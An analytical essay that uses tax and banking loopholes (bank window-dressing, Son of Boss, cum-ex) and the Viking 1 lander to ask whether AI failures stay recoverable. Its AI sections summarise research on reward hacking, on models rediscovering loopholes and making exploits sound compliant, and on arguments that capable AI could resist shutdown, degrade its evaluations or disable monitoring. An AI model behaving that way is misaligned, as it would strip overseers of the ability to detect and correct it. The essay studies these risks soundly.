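# Recoverable Losses, Late Enforcement and the Oversight of AI

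## The argument from late enforcement and the objection to it

Gaming a rule or a measure means meeting its letter while defeating its purpose. Tax authorities and financial regulators have always faced gaming, and have often taken years to close a loophole after its first use. Societies absorbed the losses of those years and then changed the rules. Some people take comfort from this history and expect that artificial intelligence (AI) systems that game their developers will prove containable too. The objection is that late correction was tolerable because the losses left people able to make corrections, whereas a failure of advanced AI might take that ability away.

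The overseer is whoever sets a rule and checks compliance with it, such as a tax authority, a bank regulator or a company developing an AI system. The enforcement lag is the time from the start of the gaming to an effective correction. It consists of the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and carry out the repair.

### Gaming in taxation and banking

This general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. He observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a dealership that pays its staff per car sold will sell more cars, but some of them at a loss.

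Regulatory arbitrage is a form of gaming common in finance. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, describes it as exploiting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Suppose a bank that owns a $100 share must hold extra capital at a cost of 1 percent, but would pay only half a percent if it held a derivative (a contract whose value follows the share's) instead. The bank can then have the same economic position for $100.50 rather than $101. Ordinary price gaps close because traders buy the cheap good and sell the expensive one until the prices meet. Partnoy argues that a gap created by regulation lasts until a political process changes the rule. This helps explain why enforcement lags can be long.

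HMRC, the British tax authority, defines tax avoidance in its *Avoidance Handling Process* as bending the tax rules to gain an advantage that Parliament did not intend. A taxpayer who enters two offsetting trades and claims the loss on one, despite having no overall loss, is avoiding tax, while someone who pays into a pension and claims the relief meant for pensions is only tax planning. In its public guidance, *Introduction to tax avoidance*, HMRC warns that most avoidance schemes do not work and that users may end up paying much more than the tax they tried to save.

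Researchers have closely measured one case of gaming by large banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, introduced extra capital requirements for the banks that matter most to the global system. A bank's surcharge depends on a score calculated from its figures at the end of the business year. Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, examined quarterly data from 70 of the largest banks between 2010 and 2022. They compared banks just below a threshold for a higher surcharge with banks above or far from one. The two groups behaved alike before the surcharges began in 2016. Afterwards, the banks just below a threshold cut their derivatives business at year-end significantly more than the others did. The rule accounted for a year-end contraction of about €30 trillion in the face value of contracts, or 3 to 5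 percent of the world total. Pliszka and Schlam (2025), in *Do G-SIBs engage in window-dressing behavior?*, found that the banks reverse such cuts early in the new year. In March 2024, about eight years after the surcharges took effect, the Basel Committee proposed averaging the figures over the whole year to remedy the problem.

Those who game a rule are often more skilled than those who enforce it. In the abstract of *Regulatory Arbitrage* (TaxProf Blog, 2010), the law professor Victor Fleischer confirms the common suspicion that the rich, well-advised and politically connected escape burdens that others bear. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier likens legal loopholes to software vulnerabilities, and tax lawyers and accountants to "black-hat" hackers. Money explains part of the imbalance, since a loophole can be worth far more to a client than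 an inspector is paid. An adviser also needs to find only one gap, while the overseer has to watch the whole code. In the United States that means hundreds of thousands of pages of statutes, cases and guidance, according to Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025). AI may narrow the imbalance. In their tests, a language model came up with an apparently novel tax strategy, and they think tax agencies could use such models.

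### The same problem in the oversight of AI

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Oversight means testing a system, monitoring its conduct, and correcting or withdrawing it when it misbehaves. Developers commonly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a scoring rule (the reward function) grades the model's outputs and training shifts the model toward outputs that score well. Goodhart's law applies because training turns the score from a measure into a target. A model can then learn to score well without doing what was intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Familiar examples are models that flatter their users or pad their answers because graders favor length.

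Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that reward hacking follows from the structure of the situation and is not a bug that engineers can remove. In their model, good work has many dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the AI system has limited effort to divide among them. Let *w* be the true importance of a dimension and *r* the weight that the evaluation gives it. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the degree to which the score, rather than the developer's real aim, drives the system's behavior. The system then treats a covered dimension as if its weight were λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*, and an uncovered one as if its weight were only (1 − λ)*w*, so it shifts effort away from whatever the evaluation misses. Giving the system more tools makes this worse, because tools interact in pairs and the number of quality dimensions grows roughly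 with the square of the number of tools. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast, the covered share falls toward zero. Wang and Huang compare the resulting cycle of patching and renewed gaming to regulatory arbitrage. However, their proof shows only that effort is misdirected, which does not imply disaster, and a system with λ at zero would show no distortion.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reward hacking carries over to the rules of real institutions. They built 72 simulated environments. They based 32 of these on actual regulations whose loopholes regulators had since closed, and removed the fixes. They then trained a language model to score well under each set of rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. It rediscovered about 61 percent of the loopholes that the fixes had closed. Sampling the same model many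 times without training turned up 54 percent, so the model already had much of the knowledge. Training added the rest and made the finds more precise. Each time the model found an exploit, the experimental setup added a rule against it, and the model went on to find others. In longer runs, its later strategies often kept the old mechanism while sounding more compliant with the new wording. One run, on American rules for generic drugs, found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003 and then one that the Supreme Court restricted in 2013. A language model played the part of the institutions and also judged the matches, so Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence of a mechanism, not as an estimate of real economic damage.

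*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the further steps needed to argue that strong optimization of an imperfect measure could end in catastrophe. It too starts with tax, treating profit as a corporation's reward, which lawyers hack when they find legal ways around a tax. A full list of unacceptable behavior would be impossibly long, so any goal that people give a machine leaves something out, much as King Midas forgot his food and his daughter when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The omission may not matter until an optimizer is strong enough to reach the outcomes it affects. A strong optimizer told to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases might judge that the best way is to eliminate all life. Almost any goal is also easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and controls its surroundings, which gives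 the system a reason to resist shutdown. Finally, a capable system could take over the mechanism that issues its reward, which the paper compares to a grizzly bear that did tricks for fish as a cub and is now strong enough to take them.

### The optimistic reading

Optimists can grant that AI systems will game their overseers and still doubt that the gaming will end in catastrophe. Their case from history has the following form:

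1. Skilled and well-funded actors have gamed the rules of taxation, banking and other institutions for decades.
2. Enforcement often came late.
3. The damage stayed bounded all the same.
4. So the damage from AI gaming will probably stay bounded too.

Some figures support the claim that the damage is bounded. HMRC's briefing *Tackling tax avoidance*, from about 2012, put the yearly cost of avoidance at around £5 billion, or 1 percent of the tax due. This is the overseer's own estimate, but the true figure would have to be many times higher before avoidance threatened the British state. The argument is weakest when it moves from past institutions to AI, because it assumes that AI systems resemble those who gamed the institutions in whatever respect kept the damage down.

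The four-step argument is a reconstruction, but two writers have defended comparisons close to it. One is Katja Grace, in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). ("X-risk" is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster.) She replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard argument for existential risk from AI. Corporations pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual, seek power, and have aims that do not match human aims. By the same logic they should be an existential danger, but hardly anyone thinks they are, so she concludes that the argument "proves too much". Grace anticipates the reply that corporations consist of humans, or are not smart or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She answers that people making the argument about AI should then name those features and show that AI differs in them. Her claim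 is narrower than the optimistic reading because it concerns the burden of argument, not how fast regulators act. She also still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) contend that her points either have answers in existing work or no longer apply if the argument is changed slightly.

The economist Robin Hanson comes closer to predicting that the damage will stay bounded. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he expects something like "lawful capitalism", in which many organizations supply many AIs, and law and competition push them toward civil behavior. Makers and their customers bear most of the harm from any alignment failure, so they have good reason to test and monitor. The worst failures would resemble military coups or managers stealing from a firm's owners, which usually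 do little harm to the rest of the world. He would extend liability law to cases where outsiders could suffer more. Hanson does not rule out a violent seizure of property in which most humans die, but he thinks the threat of punishment and the fear of becoming the next target deter such seizures today and could continue to.

He also answers the worry about skill. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he cites economists' research on agents, people who act on someone else's behalf and may serve themselves instead. That research has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents and predict modest losses. He suggests that a twelve-year-old monarch is not obviously worse off with more capable ministers.

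But other things may not stay equal. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson note that agents can extract more when their tasks are complex and hard to monitor. The tasks of advanced AI may well be both, though competition between easily copied AI systems could limit how much they extract. In *And the AI would have got away with it too*, Stuart Armstrong argues that nobody can count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents.

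The historical record looks worse when more cases are included. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to Grace on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the most powerful human organizations are states, which built nuclear arsenals and apparently came close to using them several times. Tim O'Reilly draws a gloomy lesson even from companies. His *The Alignment Problem Is Not New* (2023) borrows the description of corporations as "slow AIs" and cites Purdue Pharma, which marketed the opioid OxyContin as non-addictive. The company was eventually punished, but most of the damage was already done. American society survived the loss, but the people who died could not be compensated.

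### The objection in premises

The objection accepts that the damage in the tax and banking cases stayed bounded, and concerns the reason why:

1. The damage stayed bounded because every loss during the enforcement lag was recoverable: society outlasted it, and the overseer could still detect the gaming, decide on a response and change course.
2. The oversight of advanced AI may lack that condition.
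3. The comparison therefore supports optimism about AI only where the condition holds.

The banks' year-end behavior meets this condition. Delay increased the harm from the gaming but did not reduce the Basel Committee's ability to correct it. While the banks shrank their books each December, the committee kept its staff, authority and supply of data. Economists had time to study the pattern, and the committee could propose a new rule to banks that could not abolish the committee.

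This argument is also a reconstruction, though its parts are in print. It holds that competition and liability restrain AI systems only while those systems stay within the legal order, since customers cannot switch to a rival product if the first one has dismantled the courts and the army. The closest published statement is *Can't we limit damage from AI systems*, an explanatory page that answers Hanson directly. In a passage that Hanson quotes to dispute, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes humans gradually losing influence until "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure". Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that bargains between humans tend to hold while neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that sufficiently capable AI might end that balance. Wang and Huang conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability,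 a system stops gaming its evaluation and starts to degrade the evaluation itself. They analyze this threshold only partially, but a system past it would be attacking the overseer's ability to detect anything.

The two arguments mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. Case records can settle the historical questions of whether skilled people gamed the rules, whether enforcement lagged and whether the losses were recoverable. The 2008 crisis is a harder test of these claims than any tax scheme.

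The claim that recoverability explains the outcome is theoretical, and there are competing explanations. Hanson would credit liability, competition and the fear of retaliation. But liability requires a working court, and competition requires customers who are free to leave, so his explanation depends on losses that leave those institutions working. The claim that strongly optimizing a flawed measure tends to produce extreme outcomes is also theoretical, as is the economists' finding that clever agents extract only modest gains.

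Whether an AI failure could be unrecoverable is a question about AI, and the objection claims only that one may be. Developers can clearly recover from much of today's gaming. They can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, or a coding model that passes its tests without fixing the program, and the history of late enforcement is a fair guide to failures like these. The disagreement is about what some writers call the first critical try, the first occasion on which a failure of alignment would leave humanity no chance to correct it. Someone who accepts the objection may still expect that occasion to go well, perhaps because developers will have solved alignment by then, but would need evidence for this other than the history of tax enforcement.

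## What it means for a loss to be recoverable

"Recover" can mean that a country's output grows again after a recession, that a fraud victim gets the money back, or that a patient gets well after an operation. The objection to the optimistic reading depends only on whether anyone can still correct the problem after the loss. Repayment and survival matter to the argument only where they affect that.

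### Four kinds of loss

The following definitions apply to a particular system, such as a company, an economy or humanity, and to whoever oversees it:

- A compensated loss is one that somebody later makes good to the people who bore it.
- A survivable loss is one that the system outlasts, whether or not anybody makes it good.
- A recoverable loss is a survivable loss that also leaves the overseer able to detect problems, decide what to do and change course.
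- A terminal loss is one after which no further correction is possible for the system.

If an overseer loses one of these abilities and later regains it, as when a flood closes a regulator's offices for a month, the loss counts as recoverable. On this reading, every loss is either recoverable or terminal, though a terminal loss does not always destroy the system.

Compensating victims is separate from recovering from a loss. When an insured bank fails, the deposit insurer repays its customers up to a limit, but the bank is still gone. The OxyContin deaths are the opposite case, since American society could still change its rules on opioids but could not compensate the dead. Whether damages were paid after a disaster is therefore poor evidence of whether the loss was recoverable.

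Survival and recoverability are easy to confuse because they go together in most familiar disasters. Under a dictatorship, however, a country may survive without being able to recover. Its people go on living and working, but voters and judges can no longer remove the ruler. If the regime falls after twenty years, the loss was recoverable, though people suffered terribly in the meantime. The loss was terminal from the start if the regime could never fall, even though the country survived. Calling a loss terminal is therefore a prediction about what people will be able to do afterwards, which the amount of damage alone does not settle.

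### Endurable and terminal risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, drew a similar line between endurable and terminal risks. After an endurable disaster, the victims can either recover from the damage or find ways of coping with it. A terminal disaster kills them or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living the kind of life they hope for. Bostrom combines this distinction with the number of people at risk, which gives six categories:

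| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Death |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom counts death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison as terminal outcomes for a person. An existential risk threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or to curtail its potential permanently and drastically. The category of global endurable risks is much wider. It includes major worldwide recessions, a world war fought with conventional weapons, and a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from each.

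*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that this sets the threshold for an existential risk needlessly high and treats mass suffering across the planet as a lesser category. Bostrom anticipates part of this objection, writing that an endurable risk may still be extremely serious and that a disaster humanity can endure may be terminal for many individuals and for persecuted peoples. Similarly, "recoverable" describes what people can still do after a loss, and a recoverable loss may be one that nobody should have accepted.

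Bostrom's classification leads him to conclude that existential risks cannot be managed by trial and error. People learned to deal with dangerous animals, epidemics, car accidents and industrial disasters such as Chernobyl largely in that way. These happened many times, and there were always survivors who could change their habits and institutions. An existential disaster leaves "no opportunity to learn from errors", so a society cannot wait to see what happens, limit the damage and then improve its rules. It has to foresee new kinds of threat, act before they do harm, and accept the moral and economic costs of acting.

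This inference is hard to fault, mainly because it is close to true by definition. If no correction is possible after a loss, nobody can correct their methods in light of it. The inference does not show which losses are terminal, and people cannot find that out by waiting for one. Bostrom gives the example of the first atomic explosion, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but those deciding whether to go ahead had to rely on what they knew then, so Bostrom counts the explosion as an existential risk at that time.

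Milder disasters can sometimes provide evidence about disasters that humanity has never experienced. Small meteor impacts, for instance, help scientists estimate the probability of one large enough to destroy the human species. Bostrom mentions this in a footnote and adds that most of the serious existential risks have no such precedent.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom repeats that the reactive approach fails when nobody can learn from failure, but he also acknowledges that the alternative is difficult. Society would have to get its precautions more or less right the first time, and few institutions can consistently meet that standard. Poor attempts at foresight could backfire. Governments might use speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security agencies or limits on civil liberties, and the total risk might even rise. The failure of trial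 and error is therefore a reason to want precautions in advance, but it doesn't guarantee that they will work.

Some of the disasters that Bostrom classes as existential leave people alive. His earlier paper uses the term "crunch" for cases in which human life continues but can never develop much further. This could happen if modern civilization collapsed after people had used up the most easily extracted coal, oil and minerals, leaving their descendants unable to rebuild it. The 2013 paper calls this an "unrecovered collapse". Bostrom cautions that anyone who proposes such a scenario needs to explain why survivors would not eventually rebuild, as one might expect them to. A crunch could also result from a world government that uses advanced surveillance or mind control to make revolt impossible.

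The world government is the closer match to a terminal loss as defined here, because billions of people might live under it, perhaps in comfort, with no means of correcting its mistakes. Bostrom's own term refers to a ruined future, while the definition here refers to losing the ability to correct mistakes. The two usually coincide, but a benevolent ruler whom nobody could ever remove would end that ability without necessarily ruining anything.

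### Recoverable for which system

The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008. This was a terminal loss for the firm, since no manager or regulator could any longer correct its mistakes for its benefit. The same event was recoverable for the American economy because the economy survived and its central bank, courts and legislature kept working.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point with a shoe company in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Designers can throw away a bad shoe and make another, but the founders get only one try at the company. His other examples include Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact with Earth in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. A scientist who had staked part of a career on the probe got no second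 attempt, while humanity as a whole lost some money and some data.

Failure at one level can even be useful at the level above. Lenders learn from bankruptcies which business plans to avoid, and regulators learn which risks to limit. They can do this because they are outside the failed firm and survive it. Humanity has no such overseer. The engineers, regulators and judges who would have to correct a disastrous AI failure are among the people it would harm.

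The choice of system matters for arguments from history, because almost any past loss looks recoverable if the system is large enough. A society can survive a loss that some of its firms, households and people do not. In the tax and banking cases, the right system is a society together with its overseers, because the optimist's evidence is that those societies went on to change their rules. For the first critical try, the right system is humanity.

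### The lasting cost of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis is a good test of the definitions because it followed years in which banks had gamed their capital rules, and economists have tried to measure the lasting damage. Economic theory suggests that output should return promptly to its old path after a recession. Shortly before the tenth anniversary of Lehman's failure, the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, observed that output was still well below that path almost everywhere, and that the reason was debated.

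In *The Financial Crisis at 10*, a letter published by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein (2018) gave one of the best-known estimates of how US output would have developed without the credit shocks of 2007 and 2008. They measured the supply of credit by how much more interest companies pay than the government, after allowing for the risk of default. They fitted their model to data from 1973 to 2006, a period with many milder disruptions, and allowed for the possibility that a credit squeeze does more harm than easy credit does good. When they removed the shocks of 2007 and 2008 from the model, output fell by 1.5 percent and came back close to its earlier trend within a few years, a mild recession like that of 1991.

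At the end of 2017, actual output was about 12 percentage points below the level the Congressional Budget Office had projected in 2007. In the model, output without the credit shocks was only about 5 points below that level, so the estimated effect of the financial crisis is the difference of roughly 7 points. *Ten years later*, Karageorge's (2018) summary for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, overstates the finding by attributing all 12 points to the crisis.

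Barnichon and colleagues convert the 7 points into a sum of money for each American. Output per person in 2007 was about $50,000 a year, so the yearly loss is

0.07 × $50,000 = $3,500.

A loss in the future counts for less than the same loss today. With a discount rate of 5 percent, a loss of $105 next year is equivalent to a loss of $100 now. If the $3,500 recurs every year without end, its total value today is

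$3,500/1.05 + $3,500/1.05² + $3,500/1.05³ + … = $3,500/0.05 = $70,000.

The letter describes this as a lifetime loss of income, but the $70,000 figure holds only if the gap never closes. If the gap lasted 30 years, the same method would give about $54,000. The figure is also an average of national output per person and does not measure what a typical household lost.

Two years later, the same bank published a much lower estimate. Foerster and Seitelman (2020), in *Permanent and Transitory Effects of the 2008–09 Recession*, divided American output from 1985 to 2019 into a trend, whose shifts are permanent, and temporary movements around it. In the version of their model that best fitted the data, trend growth slowed only once, from 3.3 to 2.0 percent a year in the second quarter of 2000. On this account, output before the crisis was unusually high, at nearly 4 percent above trend. It then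 fell by 6 percentage points relative to trend and did not recover to trend until 2017.

Some of the loss remained even after output returned to trend, because the recession had lowered the trend itself. Foerster and Seitelman estimate that in late 2019 output was still nearly 2 percent below where it would have been without the crisis. That gap was about $380 billion a year, or $1,460 per adult, in 2012 prices. The $1,460 covers a single year, while the $70,000 adds up all future years. Using 2 percent instead of 7 percent in the calculation above gives a total of about $20,000 per person.

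Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how they treat the boom before the crisis. Foerster and Seitelman regard part of the high output of those years as temporary, so they don't count its disappearance as a permanent loss. They warn that extending the boom years into the future gives a trend that is too high. In the model of Barnichon and colleagues, output would have returned close to the old trend without the credit shocks, so they count the shortfall as damage. The methods also use different evidence. Barnichon and colleagues infer the damage from what usually followed earlier credit squeezes, while Foerster and Seitelman infer it from the fall in the trend during the recession.

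Nobody can observe the economy that would have existed without a crisis, and other research has not settled how large or lasting the damage is. Barnichon and colleagues cite a study of developed countries in which output was typically about 9 percentage points lower five years after an extreme financial crisis. They also cite work on surprise changes in financial conditions that found only mild and temporary effects.

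Both San Francisco estimates nevertheless imply that the losses of 2008 were never fully compensated. The possible causes cited with these estimates include cancelled research, businesses that were never founded and workers who left the labor force. Later growth does not restore the income people lost in the meantime. Foerster and Seitelman also note that an average does not show how much better some people did than others in the recovery.

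The crisis was still recoverable for the societies that went through it, as their institutions' later actions show. The Basel Committee introduced its surcharges and later proposed a remedy for the gaming of them, and central bank economists were still measuring the damage more than a decade later. A return of output to trend would not show that the crisis was recoverable, since output could also return to trend in a country whose regulators had lost all control. If the true loss of output was 7 percent and not 2 percent, the crisis was much worse, but it was no less recoverable unless the additional damage impaired the institutions that had to respond.

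### The Viking 1 lander

Even a small mistake can be impossible to recover from if it damages the means of correcting it, as NASA found with a spacecraft on Mars. Viking Lander 1 touched down on July 20, 1976, and NASA expected its mission to last 90 days. Six years later it was still sending pictures and weather data, and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California expected it to continue until 1994. They could not physically reach the lander, but they could change its software by radio.

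In the JPL report *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, Mudgway (1983) describes how the mission ended. By early 1982, three of the lander's four batteries were losing capacity. On the advice of battery experts, the engineers wrote a new charging routine that drained the batteries to a set voltage instead of for a set time. They transmitted it on November 19, 1982, and did not receive the expected signal from the lander. At first they suspected that low voltage had tripped a switch, and tried to close it from Earth. About a week after the failure, they discovered that the new routine had overwritten the data for pointing the lander's main antenna at Earth.

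This mistake was much more dangerous because one of the lander's two receivers had already failed and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna. Every command to the lander and every signal from it therefore depended on accurate pointing data. In January 1982, the engineers had installed a fallback that would make the lander start transmitting automatically if about two months passed without a command from Earth. This was a sensible precaution against losing the second receiver, but the automatic signal had to go out through the same antenna.

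The engineers spent months trying to restore contact. They used a simulation to work out where the antenna was probably pointing, and transmitted at high power, hoping that enough of the signal would reach it from the side. Several attempts in early December could not have worked because the commands lacked a required 256-bit sequence. In one session in February they sent 312 commands. Later that month they tried to drive the antenna to the limit of its movement so that its position would match the computer's data again. They never received a reply, and the mission ended in March 1983. Mudgway reports that the engineers also considered other faults, including that the low-voltage switch had turned off the lander's computer.

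The lander may have kept working after the loss, though nobody could reach it. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), a press release from April, said that the lander might still be operating and that engineers would listen for an automatic transmission on May 5.

The engineers still had most of what correction requires. They noticed the silence within a day, identified a likely cause within about a week and devised several repairs. But they could not get a repair to the lander, and this alone was enough to make the loss terminal for the mission. Yudkowsky, who uses the case to open a wider argument about AI, describes it as an error that destroyed the mechanism for recovering from errors. (He writes that the antenna had pointed at an orbiter. According to Mudgway it pointed at Earth, and controllers had switched off the last Viking orbiter in 1980.)

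The company that develops an AI system could be in a similar position if its tools for monitoring the system or shutting it down depended on the system working as intended. A failure that disabled those tools might do little visible damage at first, but the company could not recover from it if it had no other way to regain control and nobody else could step in.

The loss of Viking 1 was recoverable for NASA as an organization, which went on to build other Mars probes but also made a similar mistake. According to Scientific American's *Human Error Caused Mars Global Surveyor Failure*, NASA lost contact with the Mars Global Surveyor orbiter in November 2006, after an error in a computer update the previous June started a chain of events that drained its power. A review board found that the staff had followed standard procedures, but that these were not good enough to catch the error. NASA had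 been able to learn from Viking 1 for 24 years, but that did not guarantee that its procedures would catch the next faulty update.

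## A tax shelter, a dividend tax fraud and the bank conduits of 2008

The objection to the optimistic reading begins with the historical claim that losses from gaming in taxation and banking stayed bounded because overseers could still correct them. We can test this claim against three well-documented cases. Son of Boss was an American tax shelter. Cum-ex was a German fraud that exploited dividend tax refunds. Conduits were companies that let banks escape their capital rules in the years before the 2008 crisis.

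### Son of Boss

In the United States, a loss on one investment reduces the taxable gain on another. Someone who makes $10 million from selling a business and loses $10 million on shares in the same year owes no tax on the sale. Son of Boss, a tax shelter named after an earlier one called Bond and Option Sales Strategies, created artificial losses for this purpose. In a simple version, an investor bought an option for $10 million, sold a nearly identical one for $9.9 million and put both into a partnership. The investor had spent only $100,000 overall, but counted the whole $10 million as the cost of the partnership share and ignored the obligation that came with the option sold. The investor then sold the share for about $100,000 and reported a loss of $9.9 million.

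Law firms, accounting firms and investment banks marketed the shelter to wealthy people in the late 1990s and 2000, according to the IRS (2004), the American tax authority. In August 2000 the IRS declared the deals abusive and ordered promoters to keep lists of their investors. It had recognized the scheme fairly quickly but took years to find the people who had used it. TIGTA's *Despite the Success Achieved, the Son of Boss Settlement Had Little Impact* (2008), a report by the inspectors who audit the IRS, explains why. The losses passed through partnerships and appeared among legitimate items in several parts of a tax return, where routine screening missed them, so the IRS had to get names from investigations of promoters and from lists obtained through the courts. Over 90 days in early 2004, it learned of at least 500 more deals.

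That May the IRS offered a settlement. Investors had to give up the whole claimed loss, pay the tax with interest, and in most cases pay a penalty of 10 or 20 percent. They could deduct the fees they had paid to promoters. Those who refused faced a penalty of up to 40 percent. The IRS's *Strong Response to "Son of Boss" Settlement Initiative* (2004) reports that more than 1,500 taxpayers applied by the June deadline, including over 300 whom the agency had not known about. By March 2005 the agency had identified just over 1,800 participants and collected $3.2 billion from 1,165 of them (IRS, 2005). One of them paid more than $100 million.

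The IRS had estimated that the deals it knew of understated tax by more than $6 billion. That figure excludes interest and penalties, while the $3.2 billion recovered includes them, so dividing one by the other does not give the share of the loss recovered. The Treasury bore the loss at first, but got billions of dollars back within five years of the original notice. The shelter never weakened the IRS's power to audit, sue or ask for new laws. In late 2004 Congress passed measures that gave the agency more information about shelters, which Senator Charles Grassley called the most comprehensive of their kind since 1986.

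The investors may have learned less. TIGTA checked whether 1,825 of them filed their returns and paid their taxes on time in the three tax years after the settlement. Of the 1,103 who had settled, 27 percent did not, compared with 32 percent of the 722 who had not settled. Lack of money was probably not the main reason, since the median investor's income rose from about $288,000 to $470,000 between 2003 and 2005. TIGTA contrasts this with a program for people who cannot pay their tax debts in full. Under that program, the IRS can reinstate the original debt if they default again within five years, a condition the Son of Boss settlement lacked. In a sample of 84 people in the program, 96 percent were meeting their obligations.

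The audit is only indirect evidence about gaming. Filing late is a different offense from buying a shelter, and the auditors did not examine whether the investors bought new shelters. The investors also chose whether to settle, so the small gap between the groups may not measure the effect of settling. TIGTA adds a noncompliance rate of 16.3 percent for the general population, but the Treasury calculated that rate as a share of the tax owed, not of taxpayers.

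### Cum-ex

When a German company pays a dividend, it withholds tax, which some shareholders can reclaim if their bank certifies the payment. If the dividend is €100 and the tax is €25, the owner of the share receives €75 and a certificate for €25. In a cum-ex deal, a trader sold shares just before the dividend date without yet owning them. The buyer had paid for shares with the dividend (*cum*) but received shares without it (*ex*), so the trader paid the buyer €75 in compensation. The buyer's bank treated this as an ordinary dividend and issued another certificate for €25. The state then refunded €50 after receiving only €25 in tax, and the participants shared the profit.

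The designers of cum-ex deals said the deals used a gap in the law. German courts have since convicted participants of tax evasion, so cum-ex lies on the border between gaming and plain fraud.

The deals peaked between 2006 and 2011, according to *Cum-Ex-Rückforderungen steigen auf 3,57 Milliarden Euro* (2026), a report by the news agency dts. A 2007 change in the law covered only sales through German banks, and the trade moved to foreign ones. A reform of how Germany withholds the tax stopped it in 2012. Punishment took much longer. Hanno Berger, the lawyer widely regarded as the architect of the scheme, left for Switzerland in late 2012. Switzerland extradited him in February 2022, and a court in Bonn sentenced him to eight years in prison that December. In November 2026, Germany's highest criminal court announced that it had upheld a fund manager's sentence for deals made in 2011, according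 to Realtid's *Fondchef får fängelse* (2026).

Some of the money might have become legally unrecoverable during this time. According to members of parliament whose questions the federal government answered (Bundesregierung, 2025), Hamburg's finance authority was prepared in 2016 to let claims against the private bank M. M. Warburg expire. The federal finance ministry intervened twice in 2017 to make Hamburg pursue the money. In 2020 parliament extended the time limit for serious tax evasion from 10 to 15 years, but for many cases even the longer period was due to end in 2025.

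Parliament has also shortened the time firms must keep accounting records from ten years to eight. The federal government replied in *Verjährung von Steuerbetrug durch Cum-Ex und Cum-Cum* (2025) that it saw no danger to investigations, because firms may not destroy records from any period under examination. That rule does not protect the evidence of deals that nobody has started to examine.

Nobody outside the tax offices knows exactly how much Germany has recovered. Euronews' *Key figure in largest tax fraud case in Germany's history avoids jail* (2025) put the total at about €3.4 billion in June 2025, and in August 2026 the finance ministry reported €3.57 billion from 208 closed cases. But the wording used by the Bundesregierung (2024) shows that the official totals combine money that the tax offices demanded back with applications for refunds that they refused. In the fund manager's case,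 the participants applied for more than €460 million, and the tax office refused every application except one worth just under €1 million, so nearly all of that sum was a loss prevented rather than money recovered.

Betriebs-Berater (2024), a legal journal, noted that the official answer did not show how much anyone had repaid. A defense lawyer told IPE (2026), a magazine for pension funds, that the tax offices had recovered only a few hundred million euros. That figure may be too low. A survey by BaFin, the German financial regulator, found that financial firms had paid or expected to pay €7.01 billion over cum-ex and a related scheme called cum-cum. They had already paid 59 percent of this, about €4.1 billion, though possibly not all of it to the tax offices. Only €2.2 billion of the €7.01 billion concerned cum-ex, according to Világgazdaság's *Bankok, biztosítók és befektetők is belerokkannak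 a német adócsalási ügybe* (2026).

Banks are much easier to collect from than individuals. Bavaria's finance ministry told the Bayerischer Landtag, the state parliament, that Bavaria had recovered or refused to credit 86.4 percent of the €410 million at stake in its cum-ex cases and had found no uncollectable debts. Berger owes about €13.6 million under the Bonn judgment. Realtid's *Cum-ex-härvans huvudfigur betalar av skulden* (2026) reports that the state has collected €45,680. At the rate of the deductions from his pension, collecting the rest would take more than a thousand years.

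Estimates of the total loss vary even more. A paper by the research service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, cites figures of €10 billion, €12 billion and almost €32 billion. The €12 billion figure came from a whistleblower's email, and a parliamentary inquiry could neither confirm nor refute it. The totals differ partly because some include cum-cum, in which a foreign owner lends shares to a German bank over the dividend date because the bank can reclaim the tax and the owner cannot. The economist Christoph Spengel (2025) puts the loss at about €7.2 billion from cum-ex short sales and about €28.5 billion from cum-cum.

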